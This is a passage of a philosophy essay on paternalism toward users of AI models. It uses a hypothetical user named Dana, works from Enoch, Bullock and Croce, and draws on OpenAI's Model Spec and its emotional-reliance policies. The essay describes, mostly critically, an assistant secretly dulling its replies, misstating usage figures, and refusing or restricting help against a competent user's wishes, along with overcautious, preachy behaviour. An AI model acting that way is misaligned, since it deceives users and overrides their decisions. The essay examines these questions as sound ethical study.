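Anyone who sincerely believes that Mr. R. could come to agree should leave him able to deliberate, so the intern can propose keeping the ventilator on for now but shouldn't propose misleading him about his prospects. If Mr. R. still prefers to die after talking things through over an extended period, the intern has to give up, and Ben-Moshe thinks his doctors should concede that this may be what he really wants.

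The case for making Mr. R. wait is also far stronger than the case for making Dana wait, because she can reconsider every evening, but he can't reconsider after his doctors disconnect the ventilator.

Ben-Moshe suggests that internal paternalism could count as a kind of soft paternalism, because it protects people from choices that aren't fully their own. But on that view, an assistant could override Dana when she is competent and well informed, and describe this as respecting her autonomy. White warned doctors about this kind of reasoning. Since Mr. R. has full capacity and understands his situation, it seems more honest to call the intern's proposal hard paternalism and ask whether it is justified.

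### Consent that nobody has given

Reflective endorsement is close to hypothetical consent, which is what a person would agree to rather than what she has agreed to. Many philosophers doubt that hypothetical consent can justify anything. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares this doubt to the thought that hypothetical water won't help anyone who is thirsty.

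He also sets out an argument that hypothetical consent is redundant. Suppose an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion to survive and would agree to it if she were awake.

1. Doctors may give her the blood because she would consent.
2. She would consent because she wants to live, and cares about the people and projects in her life.
3. If one thing holds because of another, and that holds because of a third, then the original thing holds because of the third.
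4. So doctors may give her the blood because she wants to live and cares about these things, and her hypothetical consent does no work.

The same argument may reduce the compromise to the welfare view. If Dana would endorse shorter evenings only because they would be better for her, an assistant might as well appeal directly to what is better for her.

Enoch replies with the case of a Christian Scientist who would refuse the transfusion because of her faith. Her doctors presumably think the doctrine is false, so her reasons for refusing aren't reasons for them. But they still have a reason not to give her blood, because doing so would violate commitments central to who she is. They would have the same reason if she held a different faith as deeply, since it depends on the commitments being hers and not on their content.

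If that is right, the assistant can't work out what Dana would endorse by asking what a sensible person would choose. If it always concludes that Dana would, on reflection, want eight hours' sleep and plenty of friends, it is probably describing a healthy lifestyle rather than her.

Enoch contrasts the Christian Scientist with a patient who would refuse treatment only because needles terrify him. Enoch thinks doctors may treat this patient once he is unconscious, since he doesn't identify with his fear and might wish to be rid of it. The Christian Scientist wants to refuse blood and also wants to be someone who refuses it.

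Dana's late nights could be like either refusal. If she regrets them every morning, they resemble the refusal caused by a fear of needles. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used conversational AI in a mental health crisis, suggests that over-reliance may look like this, and mentions someone whose feelings about using it conflicted with how often they used it. But it also recommends that systems watch for sustained avoidance of human relationships, and a person might fully approve of their own avoidance. If Dana's quiet evenings are part of the life she wants, ending them for her own good would be more like giving the Christian Scientist a blood transfusion.

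### Having the say

The unconscious patients can't express a view, but Dana is awake and has said no. Enoch explains why this matters by dividing autonomy into two concerns: non-alienation, which is living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which is having the last word.

Having sovereignty over one's choices and living by one's deep values usually go together, but Enoch imagines a case in which they don't. He asks his daughter for the salt, and she won't pass it because she is worried about his health. He says he understands the risk and insists, but she still refuses. She has violated his sovereignty, because how much salt he eats is up to him, but she hasn't cut him off from his deep values, since none of them is about salt.

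Hypothetical consent can sometimes secure non-alienation, as it does for the unconscious patients, but it can't replace sovereignty. If Enoch has the right to decide about the salt and has decided, it makes no difference that he would have decided otherwise under other conditions. He adds that a dictatorship whose policies suited everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship.

So an assistant could correctly work out what Dana would endorse, impose it on her, and bring her life closer to her values, yet still wrong her. Her refusal is what Groll calls "structurally decisive", which means that nobody may weigh it against the opinion of a better version of her.

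Ben-Moshe gives that better self more authority. He argues that a person's true or ideal self would endorse deferring to itself, and so can approve of the intervention. But a person can approve of an outcome without approving of someone else imposing it. Enoch reports Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. Similarly, a reflective Dana might want earlier nights but object strongly to a company enforcing them. Even if she wouldn't object, Ben-Moshe still counts acting against her present will as paternalism, and says only that it is easier to justify.

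Respecting someone's sovereignty leaves some room for guessing what she meant. If a composer seems to have made a slip in her score, Enoch thinks correcting it may respect her sovereignty. If Dana sets a limit for eleven in the morning, the assistant can reasonably ask whether she meant eleven at night. But if the composer insists that the note is right, changing it no longer respects her sovereignty, even if the change suits her deep commitments better.

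### Dana reflects and still disagrees

The compromise works well when reflection leads Dana and the assistant to the same answer. Suppose it doesn't. Dana takes a Sunday to think, reads the assistant's notes about her, and talks everything over with her sister, who is worried. On Monday she tells the assistant that she wants to carry on.

The assistant could accept this as her reflective judgement, in which case the compromise gives the same result as the sovereignty view. Or it could reply that she hasn't really reflected, because otherwise she would have changed her mind. It would then be claiming to know her reflective self better than she does, and it could repeat the claim after every Sunday, so she would count as having reflected only if she agreed with it.

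Better reasons to doubt her answer would be that she skipped the notes about the late nights, or did all her thinking at two in the morning after an argument. Someone could spot these faults in her reflection without knowing what she had concluded. A fair assistant would decide beforehand how much reflection is enough, and would doubt an answer reached in five minutes just as much if she agreed with the assistant.

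There may also be no single conclusion she would endorse on reflection. She might reach one conclusion after a weekend with her friends and another after a peaceful week alone, without reasoning badly either time. If the assistant insisted that the weekend was the right setting for reflection, it would favour one conclusion from the start.

### Values that the evenings may have changed

Three months of using the assistant may also have changed the values Dana relies on when she reflects. Sharma and colleagues warn that small distortions can compound. Someone who acts on a value judgement that isn't her own may end up in situations that reflect it, and over time her life may suit her real values less and less without her noticing. They compare this to people who "lose themselves" for decades in a relationship. If this is happening to Dana, thinking harder might only help her work out what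 follows from the altered values.

Philosophers discuss a similar problem under the name of adaptive preferences, which people form in response to what they can and can't have. In the standard example, a fox finds that he can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) makes the idea more precise by asking which alternative the person is comparing the preferred option with. Suppose Dana's friends have drifted away, and she says she would rather talk to the assistant. If she means that she prefers this to sitting alone, she is just choosing the best option she has. Her preference is adaptive in the interesting sense only if she has convinced herself that she would choose the assistant even if her friends were available.

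Some adaptive preferences, though not all, threaten a person's autonomy even when she wholeheartedly endorses them, and this is a serious problem for the compromise. Enoch describes a woman who grows up in a society where women commonly starve themselves so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She wants to do this and feels no conflict about it. Enoch thinks her endorsement may only show how deep the oppression goes. He proposes that a preference is less autonomous the more an injustice towards the person has shaped it, though he thinks preferences can also fail to be autonomous for other reasons.

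The injustice has to shape the preference in the right way. If a kidnapper locks someone in a room for years with little but a piano, and the captive comes to enjoy playing, Enoch sees no reason to discount that enjoyment once the captive is free. Enoch admits he can't say exactly what separates this case from the woman's.

By this test, it isn't enough that the assistant changed Dana's values, since jobs and marriages change people's values too. If she discovered that she likes thinking in writing and gradually lost her taste for parties, nobody has wronged her. She would have been wronged if the assistant had falsely told her that her friends looked down on her, or had used manipulative goodbyes to keep her talking. In a similar example from Enoch, a music lover comes to prefer philosophy because someone lied to her about her musical prospects.

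An assistant that avoided the problem by deferring to Dana's judgement of three months ago would let her past self veto every later change of mind. Ben-Moshe thinks that if a Jehovah's Witness suddenly agreed to accept a blood transfusion, others would have some reason to question whether the choice was fully autonomous. That may be true, but people do leave religions, and Dana may likewise have outgrown her friends.

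Enoch offers a better solution. A person can make a tainted preference her own, perhaps by learning how she came to have it and then endorsing it. Dana could reread what the assistant told her about her friends, call one of them to check, and decide that she still prefers her evenings. Enoch adds that her motives for endorsing the preference must not have the same defect, which is a good reason for her to do this thinking away from the assistant.

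Even if the user never reflects on her reliance, the developer doesn't gain a right to decide for her. According to Enoch, if a preference isn't autonomous, that weakens one reason against interfering with it but gives no reason to interfere. Her sovereignty is still a reason not to interfere.

### Defaults and questions

The case for reflective endorsement is strongest on matters that Dana hasn't decided. An assistant has to behave in some way before she tells it how, and until then it has no decision of hers to respect. It does better to go by a guess about what she would endorse than by a guess about what would keep her using it. Enoch notes that even someone who denies that hypothetical consent justifies anything can use it as evidence.

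Askell and colleagues give an example of such a default. They want Claude to help someone who relies on it for emotional support, while showing that it cares about that person having other sources of support. Dana would lose nothing by this, and she might well approve of it on reflection. Askell and colleagues also warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and they want Claude to ask when this is unclear.

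An assistant can ask its user, whereas the doctors could not ask their unconscious patient. It could ask Dana whether she would like to go back to making some decisions herself, or whether in a year's time she would be glad to have spent her evenings this way, rather than whether she relies on it too much. Nguyen and colleagues define overreliance by patterns that an observer can see in a conversation, partly because a limit on intensity would require someone to decide how much emotional support is too much. These patterns could help the assistant choose when to ask, but they can't replace the user's answer, because she can show them and still approve of her reliance.

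Suppose Dana asks which of two job offers to take, and has never said whether she wants help thinking it through or just an answer. The assistant might guess that, on reflection, she would want to understand the choice. So it explains how the offers differ and asks if she still wants it to pick one. If she replies that she has thought about it and wants a pick, the assistant no longer needs to guess what she would want.

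## What should an assistant do when it believes the user is wrong?

On most evenings, nobody needs to override Dana. She asks for help with an email, and the assistant has to choose how to respond. It could just help. It could also ask about her friends or tell her what it has noticed, and perhaps tell her again the next night. Or it could become less warm, help less, or refuse to continue.

The table lists these responses roughly in order of intrusiveness. It applies when Dana is competent, any harm to her is gradual, and the assistant would be acting only for her own good. Low confidence means roughly the one-in-five chance from the earlier invented example, and high confidence means about nine in ten.

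| Response | Sovereignty view, low confidence | Sovereignty view, high confidence | Welfare view, low confidence | Welfare view, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply silently | Yes | Yes, though she may want to know | Usually fine | Only if speaking up would not help |
| Ask a question | Yes, unless she has closed the subject | Yes, unless she has closed the subject | Yes | Yes |
| State the concern once | Yes, as a guess | Yes | Yes, if it costs her little | Yes |
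| Repeat it | Only if she agrees | Only if she agrees or the facts change | No | Sometimes, if repeating it might work |
| Change tone or style | Only openly, and she can change it back | Only openly, and she can change it back | No | Openly, given evidence that it helps |
| Reduce help | No | No | No | Only for serious harm, after milder steps |
| Refuse | No | No | No | Only for grave harm |

On the sovereignty view, an assistant that is more confident the user is wrong may state its concern more firmly, but it has no more right to limit her. On the welfare view, greater confidence can justify harsher responses, but these also harm her more if the assistant is mistaken.

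The assistant should ask Dana about the situation before saying what it thinks, because Dana may answer with a fact that isn't in the notes. It has to ask a real question, not make an accusation phrased as one, such as "Don't you think your friends miss you?"

When the assistant first raises a concern, Dana learns something. By the fifth time she already knows the concern, so another reminder can work only by wearing her down. But if she mentions that she slept through her sister's birthday lunch after a late night, the assistant can point out something her earlier answer didn't take into account.

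"Once" also has to mean once in total. An assistant that started afresh each evening could raise its concern every night as if for the first time, so it should record that it has told her, and what she answered, alongside the notes that prompted the concern.

Giving less help can look much like ordinary judgement about a task. If Dana asks which job to take, the assistant is being paternalistic if it has a view and withholds it so that she will get more practice at deciding, but not if it admits that it can't tell from what she has written. A developer may decline to offer career advice at all, since Dana's right to refuse help doesn't entitle her to demand it.

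### Is it paternalistic to tell her?

An unwelcome remark can count as paternalism on Bullock's account in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, even though Dana is free to ignore it. Epistemic paternalism is interfering with someone's inquiry for that person's own good. It can consist of withholding information or lying, but Bullock thinks it can also consist of disclosing something the person would rather not know, such as a medical condition.

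The assistant's first remark to Dana is a borderline case. The assistant hasn't consulted her, but it is hard to see how the remark interferes with her inquiry unless she has chosen to leave the subject alone. Once she has written "I don't want to know how often I talk to you," telling her that clearly interferes with it.

The assistant could first ask whether the user wants to hear what it has noticed. But the question reveals much of the answer, because the assistant would have no reason to ask if it had nothing to report. A developer could avoid this by asking all users at the start, before the assistant has any notes on them, whether they want to hear about patterns in their use.

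Suppose Dana has said she doesn't want the figures. Anyone who thinks the assistant should give them to her anyway has to explain why it matters so much that she knows them. Bullock argues that there are two possible explanations and that both have problems.

One defense of epistemic paternalism is that knowledge makes people's lives go better. On that view, it is just ordinary paternalism that uses information, and its defenders can't object to ignorance when ignorance would make people's lives go better. Bullock's examples include placebos, which she says require deceiving patients, and flattering views of oneself, which may help people avoid depression. She also discusses American officials who exaggerated the dangers of drugs. If their exaggerations had improved people's lives, someone who valued knowledge only for the sake of wellbeing could not object that the officials had misled the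 public. By the same reasoning, the assistant could tell Dana that she talks to it for ninety minutes a night, rather than the true seventy, if the higher number was more likely to get her to see her friends.

The other explanation is that knowledge is valuable in itself, whatever it does for wellbeing. Bullock doubts that this value can outweigh a person's right to decide. She imagines someone teaching you quantum mechanics by playing lectures while you sleep, though the subject doesn't interest you and has no bearing on your wellbeing. You could rightly complain, and Bullock thinks you could do so even if you had wanted to learn it.

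Bullock accepts that telling someone what they have asked not to hear can sometimes be justified. In another of her examples, Daphne takes a genetic test because her children might inherit Tay-Sachs disease. She then becomes pregnant and decides she would rather not know the result. She grows more and more anxious, but her doctor knows the test was clear. Bullock thinks the benefits of telling her most likely outweigh the harms. That seems right for Daphne, but it would make a bad general rule. If doctors told such patients whenever the news was good, those who heard nothing could infer that their news was bad.

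Croce (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, replies that improving what someone knows can outweigh her right to decide if it makes her more autonomous. He relies on Feinberg's distinction between autonomy as sovereignty over one's own domain and autonomy as the degree to which someone chooses rationally and actually governs her own life.

In Croce's main example, Sarah grew up in a small community that believes the CIA was involved in 9/11 and the Kennedy assassination. She moves to the city and asks her new friend Mary not to discuss the government with her. Mary overhears a phone call and realises where Sarah's beliefs come from. She invites Sarah to dinner and shows her evidence against the theories, along with articles on how such communities keep out contrary information. Croce thinks Mary is justified, because Sarah can now examine beliefs she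 had only absorbed. He would think so even if the discovery strained Sarah's closest relationships and made her life worse overall. The physics lectures fail his test, because knowing quantum mechanics doesn't make you more autonomous.

Dana's figures are more like Mary's evidence than like the physics lectures. If Dana asked the assistant to make six decisions for her in the first month and thirty in the third, and hasn't noticed the increase, the figures would help her decide whether to carry on.

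But Croce's reply justifies less than it seems to. Sarah's case is persuasive partly because Mary's method is gentle. Suppose Mary had secretly blocked the family's number on Sarah's phone, and this had freed Sarah from the conspiracy theories just as well. Sarah would have become just as autonomous, but few people would defend Mary, so the gain in autonomy can't be the whole justification.

Croce himself also raises the problem that if Sarah needed this kind of help, perhaps she wasn't competent to direct her own inquiry. In that case Mary's paternalism was soft, and Bullock's dilemma doesn't apply because it concerns competent people. Croce accepts either result. The difference matters more for Dana, because anyone who treats ignorance of a statistic as incompetence can set aside almost any decision she makes.

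True information can also mislead. Joshi, in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, points out that what it is rational to believe depends on a person's total evidence, and pieces of evidence can interact in complicated ways. So only someone unusually well placed can know that interfering will help. If Dana already suspects that her friends find her dull, hearing that she has stopped mentioning them might convince her that they have dropped her. The assistant would do better to give her the figures and ask what she makes of them than to present its conclusion.

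### Open disagreement and secret changes

An assistant can do what a user asks without agreeing with it. A solicitor who thinks a will is unfair to the youngest son can say so and then draft it properly, and the client won't think the solicitor has changed their mind. The assistant can likewise help Dana at eleven at night without telling her that late nights are good for her. Once she knows it disagrees, it doesn't need to remind her in every reply.

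An assistant can mislead a user by staying silent. If it praised her new routine in March but now believes the routine is harming her, she will reasonably assume it still approves. If she asks, "This is good for me, isn't it?", she may take an evasive answer as a yes. An honest answer might be, "I doubt it, but you can see more of your life than I can."

The assistant could also act on its disagreement without telling Dana, by making its replies slightly shorter and flatter each week until she lost interest. Changing tone comes before refusing in the table, but a secret change of tone can intrude more than an open refusal. Dana can respond to an open refusal by arguing with the assistant, complaining to the company or switching to another product. If the assistant secretly makes its replies duller, she will probably conclude that she no longer enjoys the conversations, and she will be wrong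 about her own tastes because of something the assistant did.

On the sovereignty view, that is enough to rule out secret changes. Someone who cares only about wellbeing can't rule them out in principle, just as they can't rule out useful false beliefs, but they have strong practical reasons to object. If the assistant states a mistaken concern, Dana can correct it, but a mistake behind a secret change may never be discovered. Users who learned of the practice would also start to wonder about every brief reply. The benefit is doubtful too, since Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a cold model left people no better off emotionally than a month with a warm one.

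A change is much easier to defend if users are told about it. The assistant could write, "I'm going to keep my replies shorter this late at night, but tell me if you'd rather I didn't." A developer can also make a model less flattering for everyone and announce the change.

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Many users never read company blogs, so a short notice in the conversation would do more for the person concerned than a public announcement. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a related training method, "safe completions", which teaches a model to give a partial or general answer when a detailed one could be unsafe. A partial answer can be honest as long as the user can tell that it is partial.

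### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI introduced the newest version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explaining that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the new version's five core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

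*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that applies closely to Dana. OpenAI warns that a model which follows instructions only literally, or aims at immediate approval, fails people where they most need it. It also warns that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces their judgement with its own and risks paternalism. OpenAI therefore wants GPT to consider how a user might respond to missing information or a chance to think. For example, GPT may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually conclude as "a decision the user has already made".

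This passage supports the milder responses in the table. It also rules out an argument the assistant might otherwise make, that Dana would agree on reflection and so has in effect agreed. Mowshowitz sums up the policy as warning people who are making a mistake and then letting them make it. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what to do in hard cases. An example about a user who had heard a concern and rejected it would be more useful than one about an angry email.

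OpenAI has also changed how it writes about autonomy. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) aimed to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to use the assistant as they needed, as far as was safe and feasible. To "avoid being paternalistic", it preferred to make as many rules as possible into guidelines, which context is enough to override. According to Newsroom America, the new value of human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

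The emphasis has moved from leaving people free to making them more capable, which is roughly the difference between Croce's two kinds of autonomy. A model trained on the new value might decline to choose a job for Dana because she needs the practice. The passage against paternalism is a reason not to decline. So is the chain of command, OpenAI's system for prioritizing conflicting instructions, which still lets users explicitly override OpenAI's user-level rules.

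The new version also has guidance on using memories and past conversations to understand what a person intends and prefers. As Mowshowitz describes it, the model should adjust to this context without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. So the assistant could use its notes on Dana to work out what she means by "the usual email", but not as a reason to give her something other than what she asked for.

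These documents describe the companies' aims. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) similarly warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to its constitution.

### Emotional reliance as a safety matter

OpenAI goes further when reliance is emotional. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) reports that the company added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models. OpenAI distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show potentially heightened attachment. It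 also added to the Model Spec that the model should support and respect users' relationships with other people.

OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations that showed emotional reliance. An automated grader scored the new GPT-5 model as 97.6% compliant with the behaviour OpenAI wanted, against 50.7% for the August version, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Clinicians who reviewed 507 responses found 42% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

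OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad answers, so the scores don't show how often its models fail in ordinary use. They also measure whether a reply matches OpenAI's idea of a good one, not whether it helped anybody. Even the clinicians, who rated replies on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

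In an example OpenAI published of the behaviour it wants, a user writes that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model replies that it is glad they enjoy the conversations, but that it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it. It explains what real people can offer and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The reply combines a stated concern with a question, so it is among the milder responses in the table. It would have been better to ask the question first, because the user never said they had stopped spending time with people.

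Such caution can also make the product worse for people who don't need it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 14 October 2025 that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health (quoted in HODL FM's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT's mental health safeguards*). He said this had made it less useful or enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems.

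OpenAI has since tried to treat teenagers and adults differently. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. The following month, OpenAI (2026) described its work on a version of ChatGPT for over-18s, based on "treating adults like adults", and promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy" replies. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a March 2026 update that reduced unnecessary caveats.

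OpenAI can aim both to discourage unhealthy reliance and to treat adults as adults, but these aims conflict in a case like Dana's. If its tests reward a model for encouraging contact with other people, the model may learn to mention her friends at every opportunity, which she would eventually call preachy. Testing whole series of conversations would help, as would marking a model down for raising a concern again after a competent adult has asked it to stop.

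OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) refers to a commitment to optimise its models' replies for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". If OpenAI keeps this commitment, there is one less reason to distrust the assistant's inference about Dana. But somebody still has to decide which of her evenings were beneficial, and she and the assistant disagree about that.

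### GPT-4o and what users may demand

A company can also end people's reliance by withdrawing a product. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the model was known for its people-pleasing style, and some users had become attached to it. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours after overwhelming requests from paying customers.

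On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had the improvements users had asked for, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models allowed it to focus on the ones most people use. This time it went ahead with the removal, although OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* notes that the model remained available to software developers.

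The users attached to GPT-4o had a right to decide how to live, but that didn't oblige OpenAI to keep offering the model. OpenAI treated their protests as information, and wrote that the feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Bob's doctor wronged him by treating his refusal of surgery as information, because the decision was his. But whether to offer GPT-4o was OpenAI's decision, so it could properly weigh the protests against other considerations.

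Even with no right to keep the model, these users could fairly demand time to replace it. In August, some had told OpenAI that they needed longer to move tasks such as creative work to another model. A therapist's patients can't stop her from retiring, but they can expect some notice and help in finding someone else. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice in January, which is plenty for someone who used the model to draft emails but perhaps too little for someone who confided in it every night. The company also had more responsibility for these users than a shop has for its customers when it stops selling a product, because they had become attached to the warmth of its model.

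Users attached to GPT-4o could also demand honest reasons. If OpenAI had withdrawn the model only because it thought they would be better off without it, they would have a complaint under Groll's authority account. OpenAI did have evidence for that view, since its clinicians had found that GPT-4o gave more undesired answers than GPT-5 in conversations about emotional reliance. The January announcement doesn't mention this finding, and the practical reasons it gives may be the only ones. If concern for attached users did play a part, OpenAI should have told them, because they might have had an answer to it.

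On the welfare view, the 0.1% figure matters less than how much each of those people stood to lose. Of 500 million users, 0.1% would be half a million people, and those who still chose an old model every day were probably the ones who would miss it most. Their loss would have to be weighed against any harm the attachment was doing them and the benefit of better models to everyone else, and usage figures can't show which is greater.

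### Three versions of Dana

In the mildest version of the case, Dana has mentioned her friends less often for three weeks and has twice asked the assistant to decide something for her. The assistant helps with whatever she asks. At a natural opening, it can say that it hasn't heard about her friends lately and ask how they are. If she replies that she saw them on Saturday, it should update its notes and drop the subject. It has no good reason to mention dependence, because most likely nothing is wrong. People who hold either view could accept this.

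Now suppose the evidence is much stronger. Dana has let the assistant see her calendar, which shows she cancelled nine of her last ten plans with friends, and has mentioned that her sister is worried. The assistant has told her what it infers, and she has read its notes, talked to her sister and taken a week to think. "You may be right that I'd be happier if I went out more," she writes. "I'd still rather live like this, so please don't bring it up again."

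On the sovereignty view, the assistant should do as she asks. It keeps helping her and stops raising the subject, but doesn't pretend to agree. If she asks in June what it thinks, it tells her. It can also make sure she knows where to find the setting for a nightly limit, in case she wants one.

The welfare view gives a less certain answer. Using the invented figures from earlier, if there is a 90% chance that her reliance is unhealthy, an hour limit would benefit her by 2.6 points on average, after subtracting 2 for the loss of control over her own life. She has already heard the concern, so the alternative is to do nothing. Anyone who trusts those numbers and cares only about wellbeing should favour the limit. But at 60%, the limit would leave her 1.6 points worse off on average, and nobody has shown that an assistant can reliably tell 60% from 90%. The earlier argument for a general rule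 of deference therefore applies to refusals like hers too.

In the last version, the evidence is equally strong but Dana's judgement is impaired. She hasn't slept for three nights, her messages no longer make much sense, and she believes the assistant will die if she stops writing. She asks it to write her resignation letter so that she can stay with it, and tells it not to mention her sister or a doctor.

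Her instructions don't have the same authority here because she is confused, not because she disagrees with the assistant. On either view, the assistant may now do more. It should tell her plainly that it will not die if she goes to sleep, and encourage her to ring her sister or a doctor even though she told it not to mention them. It should also put off writing the letter and tell her that it is doing so. If it has misjudged her state, the delay does her little harm, since she can write the letter herself or resign on Thursday instead of Tuesday. Ending the conversation would be riskier, because she may not be talking to anyone else.

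OpenAI trains its models to respond in much the same way, by not affirming unfounded beliefs and guiding people towards help. It estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and acknowledges that a system that screens for something so rare will also flag people who are well. These false positives are a good reason to prefer steps that would do little harm to someone who was only exhausted. Once Dana has slept and is thinking clearly again, the assistant should tell her what it put off and why, and help her write the resignation letter if she still wants to resign.
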